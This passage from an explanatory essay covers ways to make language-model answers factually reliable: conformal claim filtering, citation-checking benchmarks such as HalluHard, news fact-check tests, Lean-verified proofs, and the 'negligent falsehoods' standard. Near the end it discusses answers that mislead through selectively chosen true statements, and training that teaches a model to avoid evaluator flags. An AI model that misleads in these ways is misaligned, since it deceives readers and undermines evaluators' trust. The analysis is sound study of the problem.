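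People have to check some answers in advance to set the threshold. Suppose they check 99. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that would delete all its false claims. This threshold is very high if GPT-4 repeats one of the false claims every time, while an answer without false claims needs no deletions. For an error rate of 20%, the program sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 80th.

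A new question of the same kind would also have a threshold that its answer needs. This threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the other 99. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is no higher than the one the program uses, in which case the program deletes every false claim in the new answer. In general, with $n$ checked answers and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$,

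$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because the program then meets the target by deleting more, and an empty answer always counts as correct. But the promised error rate can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of checked answers. With 99 checked answers, the program can promise at most 99% correct answers, and promising 99.9% would take 999. No finite number of checked answers is enough to promise that every answer will be entirely true.

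The guarantee also requires the new question to be exchangeable with the checked ones, which roughly means that all of them could be random draws from the same collection. If people check biographies and the program then answers legal questions, the guarantee no longer applies.

It is also only an average. If three quarters of the questions are about famous people and 95% of the program's answers to those are fully correct, it can meet an 80% target even if only 35% of its answers about everyone else are fully correct. A user who asks about an obscure person can't tell from the overall figure how likely the answer is to contain an error.

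The average itself depends on which answers people happened to check. Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 answers for each of three tasks and repeatedly split them in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of fully correct answers matched the target on average but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

The program had to delete around half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies to make about 80% of the biographies fully correct. Without deletions, fewer than a third were. On questions people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. Deleting a tenth had a similar effect on mathematics problems.

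The shortened biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, leaves out his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but still mentions his newspaper, his books and his teaching. This is more useful than refusing to write about him. In mathematics, deletions can do more harm, because a correct step may make no sense without the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the original method judges each claim separately and treats an answer as factual if all its claims are.

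### Citing a source and reporting it correctly

The most common way to make an assistant more accurate in everyday use is to give it a search engine. The assistant retrieves documents, then writes an answer that cites them. It can still make claims that the documents don't support, so retrieval is weaker than a checker unless someone compares the answer with its sources.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for difficult questions. They wrote or collected 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A model playing the user asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the assistant had to cite sources for its claims. A judge built on another language model then looked up and read the sources, including PDF files, and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or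 did not support it. For programming, the judge counted a whole response as a hallucination if it contained an invented package or function.

To save money, the researchers scored only 100 of the 250 questions on each of the other three subjects and five claims from each response. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that they tested with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without → with search |
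|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate, mostly because of large improvements on research and medicine. It didn't help Opus with programming, or GPT-5.2 with legal cases. Both models date from 2025, so current assistants may do better.

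Search mostly solved the problem of invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, 29.5% of Opus's claims had content that the cited source didn't support. Since the total hallucination rate was 29.6%, about 23% of the claims must have cited a real source that didn't support them. For GPT-5.2, search reduced the share of claims with unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

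One of Fan and colleagues' examples is a claim that SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checks only whether the paper exists would miss the error. The researchers suggest that titles appear in many places on the web, while details often appear only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they may have filled in details of papers they hadn't read.

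*HalluHard* measures whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the 30% figure for Opus isn't the share of its claims that were false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two people had checked, it agreed with them 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was sound, but only 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other about support on 92.5% of the claims.

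Errors can also carry over from one reply to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucinations became more common in later replies on the subjects that required citations, and less common in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

In a separate test without long answers, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented ones and more likely to make things up about the real ones. Similarly, in the case of Andrej Karpathy's paper, a familiar name was enough to prompt an answer. Assistants may therefore need search most for subjects that are only slightly familiar to them, but that familiarity may keep them from detecting the need.

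Specialized products have had similar problems. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a study by Magesh and others in which commercial legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, although some vendors had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations.

### Questions about the news

News is a hard case for retrieval because reliable sources may not exist yet when people start asking questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has tested this since February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, when the assistants couldn't yet retrieve it, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about the claim. They found multiple errors, including one in which Grok misidentified an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack in London in March.

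Assistants did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) than in Full Fact's test. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR published its results at the end of August, so there had usually been time to refute them. That may explain part of the difference, though the two tests also differ in subject and in the assistants they cover.

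A language model can summarize a correct article incorrectly. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content, regardless of language or country.

*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes tests by Matthew DeVerna and others that bear on whether one language model could check another. Models that relied on what they had learned in training scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They still performed poorly with reasoning and web search. Giving them carefully selected evidence helped more than letting them search for it.

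### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strongest kind of checker. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. A language model can produce a proof by any method, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

Lean also avoids the main weakness of a strict checker with a database, which can only let a model repeat what is already known. Lean can confirm new results because its rules apply to proofs that nobody has written before. The model may still fail to find a proof, in which case the program releases nothing. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models in mathematics and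 test the approach on open problems.

Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the article. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, 5 is the only natural number that leaves 0 when you subtract 5 from it. But Lean's usual subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and Lean accepts a proof that there are other such numbers. The proof is correct, but a reader who took the statement in its ordinary sense would believe something false.

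A correct proof can also provide little information about the systems it seems to concern. Alpay and Alakkad provide Lean code for their theorem that text stays consistent with the knowledge base if the checker is sound. They apply it to an invented language with three tokens, "fact", "support" and "filler", and a checker that rejects only "filler". The program generates "fact" three times. Lean can confirm that this checker is sound by their definition, but that is no evidence that a checker for claims about rivers or medicine would be sound.

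OpenAI's recent mathematical work shows the difference that formal proofs make. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions found by an internal version of its Astra model. People worked with the model to turn the solutions into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each one.

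With these formal proofs, experts no longer have to search hundreds of pages for a faulty step. They can concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs. Checking these is still important, especially when a model wrote the formal statements as well as the proofs.

According to Scientific American, some experts say that two of the most exciting August results use ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had initially claimed that the problems had gone at least ten years without progress on the main result. Both faults can occur even when the theorems are true, and Lean can't detect them because it doesn't check where ideas came from or the claims in a press release.

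Only some of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 have formal proofs. For the others, readers again depend on experts, as they did in February. Because support for the claims varies so much within such a collection, it helps to label each manuscript to show whether Lean has checked its main theorem.

Few other subjects can use this method. A computer can check a proof because the definitions and rules of inference determine whether it is correct, but axioms can't establish when someone was born or whether a drug works. Lean could confirm that a dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but the weight has to come from a person or an instrument, and the formula from medical research.

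### Claims that a checker can't settle

Some questions have no accepted answer to put in a database. For example, historians disagree about how far the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War. A strict checker would stop a model from taking any position on this, while a checker built from one textbook would treat that textbook's view as fact. Other claims can't be verified, such as claims about what a person was thinking when she signed a letter. A forecast may become verifiable, but only after the reader has had to act on it.

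Developers have to choose how a checker treats subjective and unverifiable claims. When Mohri and Hashimoto labeled claims, they accepted subjective ones and rejected unverifiable ones. With the opposite choice, the same program would delete subjective claims and keep unverifiable ones, and its guarantee would be just as valid, because it holds for whatever definition of correctness the people labeling the claims use.

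One solution is to attribute the claim. "Some historians blame the treaty" is easy to check even if the question remains open, and this is often the most honest way to answer. But attribution can also make a checker accept almost any claim, since "Some people argue that the Earth is flat" is true. A reader needs to know how many experts hold a view and how good their reasons are, which can be as hard to settle as the original question.

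Checking claims one at a time also doesn't catch answers that mislead through a selection of true statements, as the shop assistants' paltering did. Deleting claims can make an honest answer misleading in the same way. Suppose a model writes that a treatment helped most of the patients in a trial and adds that the trial had only 12 patients. If fewer of the model's other answers mention the number of patients than mention the result, the program may delete the number and keep the result. The answer would then contain only true statements but leave out the main reason for caution.

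A checker could instead judge the impression that the whole answer gives. It would then have to work out what a particular reader already knows and will infer, which is much less precise than looking up a river's length.

### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

No checker can guarantee truth in general, so people need a standard that an imperfect system could meet. *Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements they should have recognized as probably false. The paper suggests that institutions test systems against this standard before and after release.

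Under this standard, a false answer isn't always negligent. If an assistant takes a wrong figure for a river's length from a respected database, its answer is false but probably not negligent. If it invents a date of birth for someone it has no information about, or describes a paper that it cites but couldn't open, its answer is negligent. Like Evans and colleagues' definition of an AI lie, the standard doesn't depend on what the assistant believes.

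It also gives developers a reason to use checkers where good ones exist. A wrong sum is hard to excuse when a calculator is available, and a proof that Lean would have rejected could become just as hard to excuse. Evans and colleagues expect such standards to rise as systems improve.

The word "should" is vague, however, because an assistant could nearly always have checked another source. Somebody has to decide how much checking is reasonable. If the penalties are severe, developers may prefer an assistant that declines most questions, so the institutions would also have to measure how informative the answers are.

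The institutions would also make mistakes, and these matter more as systems become more accurate. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and evaluators judge 95% of both the true and the false ones correctly. They will flag 95 false statements and 495 true ones, so about five in six flags will be wrong. Training the assistant to avoid flags would then mainly teach it to avoid true statements that evaluators doubt.

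Evaluators' mistakes may also be systematic. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could take over the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. A government that controlled the checker's database could make every assistant repeat its version of events, and the checker would rate them all perfectly truthful. This danger is greatest for disputed claims, where outsiders can't easily show that the evaluators are wrong.

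Publishing the evidence for each decision would reduce the danger somewhat. Ackermann and Emanuilov's program records which facts and rules led it to accept or reject each claim. If an institution published similar records, someone who disagreed with a decision could point to the entry that was wrong.
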